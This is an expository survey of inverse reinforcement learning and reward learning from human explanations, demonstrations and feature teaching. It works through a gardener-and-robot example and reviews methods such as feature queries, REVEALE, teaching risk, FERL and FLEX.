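| Lazzati and colleagues, few states | Environment, by acting from the start | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues, many states, d features | Environment, by acting from the start | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues, few states | Nothing beyond a fixed set of recordings | H⁴log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ))/(ε²p) |

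In the last row, p is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the recordings, so more data is needed when some pairs are rarely visited. The third row does not depend on the number of states. The rows from Lazzati and colleagues count only the samples needed to learn the environment. Their ε is an error in total reward, whereas for Metelli and colleagues it is an error in individual rewards, so the first two rows give different guarantees even though they have the same formula.

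Other extensions allow imperfect teachers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds teachers who are worse than the best one. Estimating the feasible set then takes more samples than with one optimal teacher, and uniform sampling remains the best strategy if the others perform nearly as well as the best. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach when no demonstrator is optimal. Lazzati and colleagues assume that the learner knows a range for the teacher's shortfall, and their sample bounds for learning the environment stay the same. The gardener with β = 1 falls short by 0.42 per trip, so a robot that expected perfection would reject the true weights, while one that allowed for any shortfall up to 0.5 would keep them among its candidates.

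## Explanations about features the learner already has

The robot can't learn an upper limit on the penalty for a flower bed by watching walks along route A, no matter how many it sees. The gardener can state one in a single sentence, because a sentence can describe the weights directly. The conclusions the robot may draw depend on the kind of sentence and on whether the gardener knows the answer.

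People seem to reason about behaviour in terms of weights. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants explained their reasoning as they learned how a robot behaves. The most common type among the 363 explanations referred to features of the environment, their costs and their trade-offs, rather than to copying earlier examples. However, participants were explaining a robot's preferences, which is a different task from explaining their own.

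### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | What the gardener says | Constraint on the costs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | "Flower beds matter" | f ≠ 0 |
| Direction | "Extra minutes are bad" | t > 0 |
| Amount | "A flower bed is as bad as five more minutes" | f = 5t, both positive |
| Reason for a choice | "I went round because of the flower bed" | t > 0 and f ≥ 4t, if the gardener would otherwise have taken C |

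Telling the robot that a feature matters excludes very little, because it rules out only a weight of exactly zero for that feature. The teacher excludes far more by also identifying the features that don't matter. Suppose the robot measures 20 features and the gardener says that only mud, flower beds and minutes count. That gives the robot 17 equations, each setting a weight to zero, so it needs three ratings instead of 20. In Abbeel and Ng's bound, going from 64 features to three lowers the sufficient number of demonstrations from about 100,000 to 2,873. This assumes that the robot can measure every feature the gardener names. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a learner that lacks some of the features.

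A statement of direction, such as "flower beds are bad", halves the space of possible weights. Three features have eight possible combinations of signs, so it would take three statements to determine them all. After one walk along A, one statement can be enough. The walk implies m ≥ 1.5t and f ≥ 4t, so if the robot also learns that t is positive, m and f must be positive too. "Flower beds are bad" would be much less useful, because a gardener who dislikes crossing flower beds might still enjoy walking.

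A stated amount fixes the ratio between two weights exactly, which route choices in the home garden never do. Even unlimited walks by a careless gardener leave a line of possible weights. If the gardener adds that a metre of mud is as bad as two more minutes, the two sentences together settle both ratios and leave only the overall scale unknown. The robot needed at least 14 comparisons just to place each ratio in one of a hundred intervals.

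### How well people know their own weights

Asking the gardener for amounts may not work, because the gardener may not know them. In an influential paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and that their explanations are mostly inferences made afterwards. Engineers who tune a driving reward by trial and error seem to be in the same position.

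Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how accurately people can report the weight they give each attribute when choosing. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices and correlated them with the weights that person reported. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

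Some of that accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The average prediction among 147 decision scientists was much lower, at 0.44 for the homes, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

To test whether participants had inferred their weights from their own choices, as an outsider could, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though only the observers were paid for accuracy. This suggests that people know something about their weights that their choices do not reveal to others.

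Even so, such reports are not accurate enough for a robot to treat them as exact equations. The reported and fitted weights differed by 0.12 to 0.21 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rescaled so that the largest is 1, the gardener's penalties are 0.4 for a metre of mud, 1 for a flower bed and 0.2 for a minute. With an error of up to 0.13, the reported penalty for a minute could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.33. Crossing a flower bed would then count the same as 3 to 14 minutes of walking, and at 3 minutes the robot would cross the bed at home.

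Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted it, including how much insight people believed they had, so a robot cannot find out whom to trust by asking them. The conditions favoured accuracy, since the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices.

A more cautious robot would treat the gardener's amount as a noisy measurement of the ratio:

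log(f/t) = log 5 + ε

If the error ε has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the robot starts with a weak prior over the ratio, it assigns 95% probability to a flower bed being worth between 1.9 and 13.3 minutes. One reliable walk along A then rules out every value below 4, which removes about a third of the probability and corrects the sentence where an error would do the most harm at home. The upper limit comes from the sentence, since the walk could not supply one.

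### Words without a scale

Most people would not give a ratio unprompted. The gardener is more likely to say that a flower bed is much worse than a metre of mud, so the robot has to decide what "much" means. If it chooses "at least three times as bad", it infers f ≥ 3m, which excludes the true costs, f = 5 and m = 2.

Units cause a similar problem. "Mud matters more than time" is true of a metre of mud and a minute of travel, which carry penalties of 2 and 1, but false of ten centimetres of mud and a minute of travel. The statement could also refer to a whole route. On route B, mud adds 4 to the total penalty and time adds 3, but if the route had only one metre of mud, time would add more. Weights on different features can be compared only for stated amounts of each, so a robot gets clearer answers by asking about two particular routes than by asking what matters in general.

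### What "because" implies

A reason for a choice is tied to particular routes from the start. "I went round because of the flower bed" suggests that without the bed the gardener would have taken route C. With no bed, route C would be two minutes of dry walking with a cost of 2t. The gardener would prefer this to six minutes of the same only if

2t < 6t, so t > 0

The walk alone did not show that time has a positive cost, because a gardener who enjoys walking would also have taken route A. With the reason, the robot can conclude that all three costs are positive, but it still has no upper limit on the cost of a flower bed.

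This reading fails when a route has more than one serious drawback. Suppose route C also had three metres of mud. Its cost would then be 13, or 8 without the flower bed, and the gardener would still prefer route A at 6. But the gardener might give the flower bed as the reason because it came to mind first. The robot would then conclude that 3m + 2t < 6t, so that a metre of mud is worth less than 1.33 minutes, when the true figure is 2.

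People may name the most noticeable feature instead of the one that influenced their choice. The results of Morris and colleagues are mixed on this. Most people who relied on one attribute could say which it was, but people were less accurate about how they had combined attributes. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% by chance. The main factor in a stated reason therefore deserves more trust than an account of how the factors were combined. Only about 40% used a full weighted sum, and the rest used one or more shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute, so a linear reward may not match the way many people choose.

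### Asking which feature mattered

A robot can ask for reasons and treat the answers as noisy. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways of driving and asked which they preferred. They then added a feature query, which asks which feature was most responsible for the difference in preference. The model of the answer is the exponential choice rule, with features as the options:

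P(names feature i | w) ∝ exp(β_f · |wᵢ| · |difference in feature i|)

Here β_f measures how reliably the person names the feature that makes the largest difference. Between routes A and C, the flower bed contributes 5, the four extra minutes contribute 4 and mud contributes nothing. At β_f = 1, the gardener names the flower bed 73% of the time, the extra minutes 27% of the time and mud less than 1% of the time.

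For a perfectly reliable gardener, the answer "flower bed" means that the bed made at least as much difference as the minutes. Together with the preference for A over C, it implies

f ≥ 4|t|

If the robot knew nothing about the signs of f and t, the comparison alone would leave half of the possible directions for these two weights. The named feature would reduce that to about 8%, ruling out in particular a gardener who goes round mainly because they enjoy walking. But if the robot already knows that flower beds and minutes are both bad, the answer adds nothing, because only the flower bed could have made route A the better choice.

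The answer is more useful when several features count against the same route. Suppose route E crosses one metre of mud and one flower bed in two minutes. If the teacher prefers A to E, the robot learns that m + f ≥ 4t. If the teacher also answers "flower bed", the robot learns that f ≥ m and f ≥ 4t, so avoiding the flower bed would justify the detour even without the mud.

When answers are noisy, the benefit of an explanation can be modest. Suppose both reliabilities are 1 for the robot that considered only two possible penalties for a metre of mud, 2 and 1. If the gardener prefers A to B, the robot's belief that the penalty is 2 rises from 50% to 73%. If the gardener also names mud, it rises to 88%. A second, independent comparison in which the gardener again preferred A to B would also have raised it to 88%.

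Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are known, so the robot can learn from the named feature even if the person got the comparison wrong. The disadvantage is that, under this model with β = 1, the gardener would prefer A to C and then name minutes about one time in five, even though A takes longer. Basu and colleagues also mention an alternative model in which people name only features that favour their choice.

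The method was tested on a driving reward with seven features. The robot chose each question by estimating how much of its current belief the answer was likely to eliminate. With simulated people who never made mistakes, adding feature queries improved all four measures of accuracy, including regret in test environments.

In a small pilot study with real people, participants unexpectedly made more reliable comparisons when the robot also asked about features. The estimated β for comparisons was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without them. At those values, a person comparing two drives whose rewards differ by 1 would pick the better one 99.6% and 83% of the time, respectively. Basu and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have been easier, because their method favours pairs that differ in only a few features. Later simulations of noisy people used a different reliability for each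 method, so their results combine the benefit of knowing the feature with the benefit of easier comparisons.

The estimated reliability of the named features was about 3.8, so people's answers were far from random. In simulation, letting people say "I don't know" also helped. For one set of true weights, the probability that the robot gave to similar weights rose from 0.6 to 0.8. However, when the robot planned its questions around such answers, that probability fell to 0.23, so the more realistic model of the person made its choice of questions worse.

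In the main study, ten people answered 20 queries of each type and then compared the resulting driving styles in ten new situations. They chose the style learned with feature queries 74% of the time. Most found the extra questions useful and said that answering them made the comparisons easier. But each feature query asked for two answers, so the study does not show that a feature query is a better use of a person's time than another comparison.

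### When the teacher leaves a feature out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also draw conclusions from the features that people do not mention. When someone prefers one option and says which features mattered, their learner assumes the other features were irrelevant to that comparison. It then swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and assumes the preference stays the same. If k unmentioned features differ between the options, one answer yields up to 2ᵏ − 1 extra comparisons.

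Suppose the gardener prefers A to C and mentions only the flower bed. The learner swaps the two routes' times and adds a comparison in which a two-minute dry route beats a six-minute route across a bed. This implies f + 4t ≥ 0. Together with f ≥ 4t from the original choice, it gives f ≥ 4|t|, the same constraint that the feature query gave.

The two methods disagree about route E. If the gardener prefers A to E and mentions only the flower bed, swapping mud and minutes in every combination gives

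f ≥ |m| + 4|t|

The true costs violate this, because 5 is less than 2 + 4. The gardener gave an honest answer about the main reason, but the learner treated it as a complete list. Under Basu and colleagues' rule, the same answer implies only that the bed mattered more than either the mud or the minutes, which is true. A robot that learns from omissions should therefore ask for every feature that mattered.

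Peng and colleagues ask people which option they prefer overall and also which they prefer on individual features, such as the size of a mushroom. Each feature answer shows the direction of the person's preference on that feature. Their learner fits a single linear reward to both kinds of answer, with an adjustable setting for how much each kind counts. On a mushroom-picking task and a flight-booking task, it reached accurate rewards with fewer comparisons than a learner that saw only overall preferences, and it also did better than a learner that used only the feature information. In a study with people, the richer questions did not significantly increase the effort of answering. The method needs preferences that break down into features, and some may not. For example, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounce.

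### Explaining the actions not taken

An explanation can also compare the chosen action with one the teacher passed over. Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*, a pilot study with two programs playing Papi's Minicomputer, a two-player arithmetic game. One program planned three moves ahead and taught the other. It demonstrated what it would do in ten random states. To explain a move it was actually making, it gave the difference in reward between that move and each of up to three alternatives.

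The learner used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. It learned either from its own experience alone or with the addition of demonstrations, explanations, or both. Tulli and colleagues ran each condition 100 times, with 100,000 examples per run. Learners that received explanations needed the fewest examples to win most of their games. Demonstrations gave a slight advantage, mainly early on, and combining the two brought no further improvement. Tulli and colleagues had expected the combination to work best and concluded that, overall, the data did not confirm their hypothesis.

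The pilot does not test reward inference. Even the demonstrations included their rewards, so the learner had to find good moves rather than work out what the teacher valued. Tulli and colleagues suggested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a better way to separate the signals. Tulli and co-authors followed this up in a 2022 paper on learning from explanations with maximum likelihood IRL, which Vroman applied to demonstrations.

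For a robot that does have to infer the reward, such an explanation can replace an inequality with an equation. The gardener's walk along A shows that 2m − 3t ≥ 0. If the gardener adds that route B would have been worse by 1, the robot knows that 2m − 3t = 1. Doing the same for route C gives f − 4t = 1. Relative ratings gave the same equations, so the same line of possible weights remains. The gardener also has to state a number for how much worse an untaken route would have been, which may be harder than naming the feature that ruled it out.

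### When the learner explains its reward

So far, the teacher has had to produce the explanation. In a framework called REVEALE, the learner explains the reward it has inferred and the teacher checks it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) illustrates the need for this with a car that learns from recorded driving. The driver always stops for a person walking dogs, but the recordings never show dogs on their own. The car might infer that it should stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All of these rewards fit the recordings, and more recordings from the same streets would not show which one is right.

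The car's explanation is a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each feature contributes to the reward in a given state. In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, by the same three researchers, the car assigns 0.5 to the combination of a person and dogs, 0.25 to a person and 0.15 to dogs. From these numbers, a teacher can tell that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even though neither the teacher nor the car has encountered that situation.

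The method works as follows:

1. The learner starts with pairs of trajectories, each ranked by which is better, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable reward.
2. For a set of test states from the same data, it shows the teacher the reward and the attributions.
3. If the teacher approves an explanation, the learner treats it as exactly right. If not, the teacher either corrects the numbers or ranks the explanation against another, which the learner generates from a different plausible reward.
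4. The learner discards every reward that conflicts with the answers and repeats the process until all its explanations pass.

Let X(R) be the attributions that a reward R produces in the test state, and let D be a measure of the distance between two lists of attributions. An approved or corrected explanation X* requires

D(X*, X(R)) = 0

If the teacher ranks X₁ above X₂, the reward must satisfy

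D(X₁, X(R)) < D(X₂, X(R))

#### How much each answer settles

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much the reward changes when a feature changes slightly. For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights in every state. One exact correction therefore reveals all the weights, but a teacher who could give it could also have written down the reward. Mahmud and colleagues present learning from exact corrections as the ideal case and expect such corrections to be hard to collect outside simple domains.

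Approval is easier to give but just as binding, so careless approval is dangerous. Suppose the robot shows costs of 2, 4.2 and 1, and the gardener approves them because they look about right. The robot then fixes the cost of a flower bed at 4.2 and crosses the bed in the neighbouring garden, although the gardener would have taken the dry detour.

Ranking asks less of the teacher. Mahmud and colleagues measure similarity by the angle between two lists of weights, so each ranking gives the inequality

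w·(X̂₁ − X̂₂) > 0

where the hats mean that both lists have been scaled to length 1. If the pairs are random, each ranking removes half of the remaining rewards on average. Removing x% of them takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) rankings, which is about 7 for 99% and 10 for 99.9%. The researchers note that real explanations may not be random in this way.

These inequalities resemble those from comparing routes, but they do not depend on which routes the garden offers. No walk in the home garden, even by a careless gardener, can separate the true costs (2, 5, 1) from (0.5, 1, 0). Suppose the robot shows the gardener the costs (3, 6, 1) and (0.5, 1, 0). The first list is closer in angle to the true costs. When the gardener picks it, the robot learns roughly that t > 0.03m + 0.07f, which rules out the second list. Without this ranking, ruling it out would have required a different garden.

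This works only if the gardener and the robot judge similarity the same way, as the analysis assumes. Suppose the robot shows (1, 2.5, 0.5) and (2, 5, 2). The first has the right trade-offs at half the scale. The second has the right weights for mud and flower beds but doubles the weight on minutes. A gardener who checks the numbers one by one would probably choose the second, and the robot would then discard the true weights.

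#### Why absolute values lose the sign

Mahmud and colleagues also test saliency maps, which show the absolute value of the gradient. A saliency map shows how much a feature matters but not whether it is good or bad, so even after an exact correction, up to 2ᵈ sets of weights are still possible for d features, one for each combination of signs.

In the garden example, a correct map shows the sizes of the three weights (2, 5 and 1) but not their signs, which leaves eight possibilities. One reliable walk along A eliminates six of them. Mud and flower beds are bad in both of the remaining two, which differ only in whether an extra minute lowers or raises the reward by 1. The explanation "Extra minutes are bad" would decide between them. Demonstrations can therefore supply much of the missing information, but only about features that affect the teacher's choices in the data.

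#### Results in five domains

The experiments covered three linear rewards and two rewards represented by neural networks. In each domain, the training data contained a trap:

- In WaterWorld, water is always in the same places, so the learner may blame the location and not the water.
- In DogWalk, dogs never appear without people.
- In LavaLand, lava never appears.
- In AVNav, a route-planning task, roads with good mobile reception also tend to have bad accident records.
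- In CoinRush, coins and enemies always have the same colours.

When the reward function is a neural network, its gradient differs from state to state, so one correction no longer reveals the whole function. The learner minimises two errors at once, one for the ranked trajectories and one for the explanations. When the teacher ranks explanations, the explanation error uses an exponential choice rule in which the teacher tends to pick the explanation closer to the intended one.

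The table shows the average reward in new test environments when the teacher ranked explanations. LIME estimates attributions by fitting a simple linear model to nearby states.

| Method | WaterWorld | DogWalk | LavaLand | AVNav | CoinRush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked trajectories only | −6.33 | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.20 | 0.00 |
| With gradients | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.41 | 29.11 |
| With saliency maps | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.51 | 28.57 |
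| With LIME | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −5.07 | 29.34 |
| True reward known | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought the learner to within 0.01 of the best possible reward in all three linear domains. More trajectories could not have done this, because accuracy on new pairs of trajectories stopped improving after 128 training trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks. But the learner needed 64 ranked explanations to reach its highest accuracy with linear rewards, although in theory seven would remove 99% of the possibilities.

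Saliency maps worked well in WaterWorld, where the learner only had to find out which feature mattered. They did badly in LavaLand and DogWalk, where it also had to find out whether the feature raised or lowered the reward. A learner that gets this wrong can do more harm than one that ignores the feature. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that any of the three kinds of explanation improves on ranked trajectories alone, but in DogWalk the saliency maps made the average reward almost four times as bad.

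The size of the benefit also depends on the test. *REVEALE*, an earlier workshop paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, used versions of the same five domains. In its version of CoinRush, ranked trajectories alone earned 33.3 out of a possible 35, which left explanations little room to help, and ranked LIME explanations lowered the reward to 32. Saliency maps again lowered the reward in DogWalk, from −6.1 to −13.5.

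Neither paper describes any human testers, and the theory assumes that every ranking is correct. With linear rewards, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the intended weights, because the learner gives zero probability to any reward that violates a constraint. The workshop paper offers a softer rule that only lowers the probability of such rewards, which suits human teachers better. Mahmud and colleagues plan, in their later paper, to add explanations in ordinary language and guarantees that allow for human checkers of varying accuracy. A robot's explanations can also prompt the teacher to give new demonstrations, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026).

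## Explanations that teach a missing feature

So far, the robot has been able to measure everything the gardener cares about. Suppose instead that it has no feature for flower beds. The gardener still walks round them, and the robot has to account for the detours using only its features for mud and time.

### What the robot infers without flower beds

To this robot, route C is a dry two-minute walk and route A is a dry six-minute walk. When a perfectly reliable gardener takes A, the robot infers that

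6t ≤ 2t, so t ≤ 0

It concludes that the gardener enjoys walking, or at least does not mind it. Repeating the walk does not change this.

A careless gardener's mistakes do not help either. If this robot fits the exponential choice rule to the earlier 100 trips, it gets almost the same weights as the robot with all three features that started from zero, including a reward of 0.25 for each minute of walking. These weights predict the trips perfectly, so more trips would only reduce its uncertainty about them.

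If the robot already knows that the penalty for a minute is 1 and that β = 1, it misjudges the penalty for mud instead. It expects the gardener to take the quick, dry route C almost every time. When 21 trips go through the mud, it infers a mud penalty of only 0.15 per metre. It would then wade through six metres of mud to save a minute, and at home it tramples the flowers. But this robot at least has a sign that its model is wrong, because the model predicts that the gardener will take route A on 1.4% of trips and the true figure is 58%.

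Ratings would expose the problem sooner, because the gardener's −6 for route A implies a penalty of 1 per minute, while the −7 for route C implies a penalty of 3.5 per minute.

### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues measure how much harm a missing feature can do. In their model, the reward is linear in the features φ(s), with weights w* scaled to length 1, but the learner observes only Lφ(s), where L is a matrix. L may drop some features or mix them, as a sensor would if it reported mud and flower beds together as "soft ground". A change v in the feature counts is invisible to the learner if Lv = 0. The teaching risk is the most that the true reward can change along an invisible direction of length 1:

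ρ(L; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Lv = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The risk is 0 if the learner can see everything that affects the reward and 1 if it can see nothing that does. For the robot that lacks the flower bed feature, the risk is 5/√30, or 0.91, where √30 is the length of the gardener's weights before scaling. A robot that lacked only the mud feature would have a risk of 0.37, and one that lacked only the minutes feature would have a risk of 0.18.

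The risk appears in a performance guarantee. Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature counts match the teacher's, μ_E, to within ε as far as the learner can see. Then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| < ε/σ(L) + ρ(L; w*)·D

Here D is the greatest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and σ(L) is the smallest factor by which L scales a direction perpendicular to the invisible ones. If L only drops features, σ(L) is 1. The proof splits the difference in feature counts into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part has length at most ε/σ(L). The invisible part has length at most D and changes the reward by at most ρ per unit of length. More demonstrations can shrink the first term but do not change the second.

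Adding a dry six-minute path across a flower bed in the home garden shows the effect of the second term. The robot cannot distinguish this path from route A. If it takes the new path, it matches the gardener in mud and minutes but still loses 5.

For a learner like this, the behaviour that earns the most reward may not be the best demonstration. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, in which the learner recognises only the middle cell. If the teacher goes to the right-hand end and stays there, the learner can match everything it saw by going to the left-hand end, where the reward is lowest. A teacher who moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right earns less, but the worst the learner can then do is move between the middle cell and the one to its left.

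Haug and colleagues also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero and the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary, truly optimal behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. That mismatch would warn the learner. The three routes in the home garden form a triangle with sharp corners, so the learner may get no warning, because A can still look like the best route for someone who enjoys walking.

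### Choosing which feature to teach

The teacher can lower the risk by giving the learner a new feature, which adds a row to L. For a robot, this could mean a new sensor. For a human learner, it could mean hearing about a quantity they had overlooked. Haug and colleagues' algorithm, TRGREEDY, repeats two steps:

1. The teacher adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most.
2. The learner looks again for a policy that matches the teacher's feature counts, now including the new feature.

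If the robot measures only minutes, its risk is 0.98. Adding mud would lower it to 0.91 and adding flower beds would lower it to 0.37, so the gardener should teach flower beds first.

In this model, a feature can be any weighted sum of the true ones, so the teacher could add w* itself. The robot would then have a sensor that measures the gardener's reward, and the risk would fall to zero in one step. But the teacher would have given the robot the reward function it was supposed to infer. Haug and colleagues therefore allow only features from a fixed, finite list. They argue that sensors are expensive and limited in availability, and that human learners need features they can interpret.

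The list of features has to exclude more than w*. Suppose the robot measures minutes and the gardener adds a "damage" sensor that counts 2 for each metre of mud and 5 for each flower bed. This also brings the risk to zero, because those numbers already set the trade-off between mud and flowers. Teaching a feature is separate from teaching its weight only if the listed features are simple quantities.

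The choice of feature also depends on the units of measurement. If the robot measured mud in stretches of ten metres, the weight on mud would be −20 and TRGREEDY would teach mud before flower beds, although nothing in the garden had changed. This problem did not arise in the experiments, where each feature marked one block of cells in a grid.

All the teachers and learners in the experiments were programs. The main comparison used a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features, and the teacher could choose from 70 randomly generated features. Over 100 runs, learners taught by TRGREEDY did much better than learners who received random features. A teacher that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature did slightly better than TRGREEDY, but it needed far more computing time and had to know the learner's algorithm. In a separate test, learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk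 fell. Many learners with a high risk also did well, so the guarantee is often too pessimistic.

### Detecting that a feature is missing

TRGREEDY requires a teacher who knows exactly what the learner cannot see. A gardener may not know this, so it helps if the robot can detect that it lacks a feature. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate the rationality parameter β together with the weights, which it keeps at length 1 to fix the scale. If the teacher looks almost random under every set of weights, the robot is probably missing a feature.

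Suppose the robot has the right penalties for mud and travel time but no feature for flower beds. Under its reward function, the gardener's 100 trips average −5.37, while routes chosen at random would average −5. The best-fitting β is therefore zero, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the trips.

Bobu and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that carried a cup. In one example, a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot treated the pushes as evidence about that distance, and its movements became erratic. When it estimated β, it mostly ignored the pushes, so it avoided learning something false but still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

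The check fails when the wrong features explain the behaviour well. If the robot considers that the gardener might enjoy walking, it can explain every trip a reliable gardener makes along A, so its estimate of β will be high. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to be worse for robots that consider a wider range of rewards. More varied demonstrations fix the problem. If the gardener took the shorter of two dry paths with no flowers nearby, the robot would have to reject the idea that the gardener likes walking.

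### Showing a feature with traces

Once the robot knows that a feature is missing, the gardener has to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) use feature traces for this. The person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, so that its value falls along the way. The gardener would place the robot in the middle of a flower bed and lead it out onto the lawn, then do the same in other directions and from other beds.

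The method, FERL, trains a neural network to give each state a value for the new feature. It treats every pair of states in a trace as a comparison in which the earlier state should have the higher value. It then fits the network to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, using the feature's value in place of the reward. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the main experiment, gives 741 comparisons. FERL also trains the network to give the starting points of all traces the same high value and their end points the same low value. If a trace has to start or end at a value between these two, the person can add a rating.

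The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then returns to the correction it could not explain and uses it to adjust that weight. If the gardener had pushed it from route C to route A, which crosses fewer flower beds, the robot would increase the penalty for crossing them. It leaves its other weights unchanged, so it does not infer from the four extra minutes that walking is good.

A trace shows where a feature is high or low but not how much it matters. It also suits gradual features better than abrupt ones. The gardener cares whether the robot steps on a bed, but a network trained on walks out of the bed would probably learn how close the robot is to the flowers. Bobu and colleagues expect that teaching features with sharp boundaries will be cumbersome, and people may not know how to show something as abstract as comfort.

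The alternative is to learn the reward directly from raw measurements. For the robot arm, these were 27 numbers giving the positions of its joints and nearby objects. The researchers compared FERL with a version of maximum entropy IRL that trained a neural network on demonstrations. In each of three tasks, both methods started with two features and lacked a third, such as horizontal distance from a laptop. Demonstrations averaged 61 states and traces 39, so the baseline had more data. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Its error fell steadily with more data, while the baseline's did not.

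*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a robot that starts with no features. Four traces were enough to teach simple features such as height above the table, but complex features needed more. For a reward with three features, the baseline had 30 demonstrations, while FERL had 30 traces and three demonstrations. Based on average lengths, that is about 1,920 recorded states for the baseline and 1,120 for FERL. The two methods produced equally good behavior when the reward had one feature, and FERL produced better behavior when it had two or three. The baseline did not match FERL on those rewards with the demonstrations it was given, so the experiment does not show how many demonstrations the traces replaced.

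An expert produced those traces. The researchers also asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, using ten traces for each. The features they taught were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature, the novices' features still led to a better reward than the baseline, which learned from expert demonstrations on a real arm. When every feature came from novices, FERL had no reliable advantage. The participants knew which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify a robot's missing features themselves.

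### Editing the features with words

The gardener could also just say, "Mind the roses!" *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses such corrections to decide which features the reward should contain and demonstrations to set their weights. A language model, GPT-4o, makes up to three kinds of edit after each correction:

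1. It adds a feature if the existing ones do not cover what the person said, and writes code to compute it.
2. It generalises features that are too narrow, for example by turning distance from roses into distance from flower beds.
3. It removes features that no longer seem relevant.

Maximum entropy IRL then fits the weights of the remaining features to the demonstrations.

An earlier system, described in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), only adds features. The FLEX experiments compared FLEX with this system, a method that starts from a long list and only removes features, and a method that prompts the language model to rewrite the whole list at once. In small grid worlds, each method received a flawed set of features and one correction, such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The table shows the average reward on a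 scale from 0 for the worst route to 1 for the best.

| Edits needed | FLEX | Adding only | Removing only | Rewriting the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Remove and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
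| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

These tests were chosen to require FLEX's own three operations, so they show that each operation is useful but not how often real corrections need it.

A second experiment used sequences of five corrections on a simulated robot arm. In one sequence, the arm carries coffee and the user wants to protect all electronic devices. At the fourth stage, a phone lies next to a laptop, and the arm avoids both, although its only relevant feature is distance from the laptop. At the fifth stage, the laptop is gone and the arm passes over the phone, which reveals the missing feature. FLEX learned the intended reward within one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

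In one study, 12 participants compared the robot's movement with the intended one, then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only system for task performance, understanding of what they wanted, and leaving other behaviour unchanged. The researchers had set the preferences in advance, using ones most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

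The language model sometimes misinterpreted corrections even in the simple grid worlds. In 105 trials of each operation, it made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding a feature, 5.7% when generalising one and 3.8% when removing one. According to the paper, personal or counterintuitive preferences are harder because the model relies on common sense to work out what a correction means. For example, if the gardener protects the roses because they were a gift, a model that generalises to all flowers will send the robot on needless detours. Wrongly removing a feature may do more harm than wrongly adding one, because demonstrations can give an irrelevant feature a weight near zero but cannot give a weight to a missing one.

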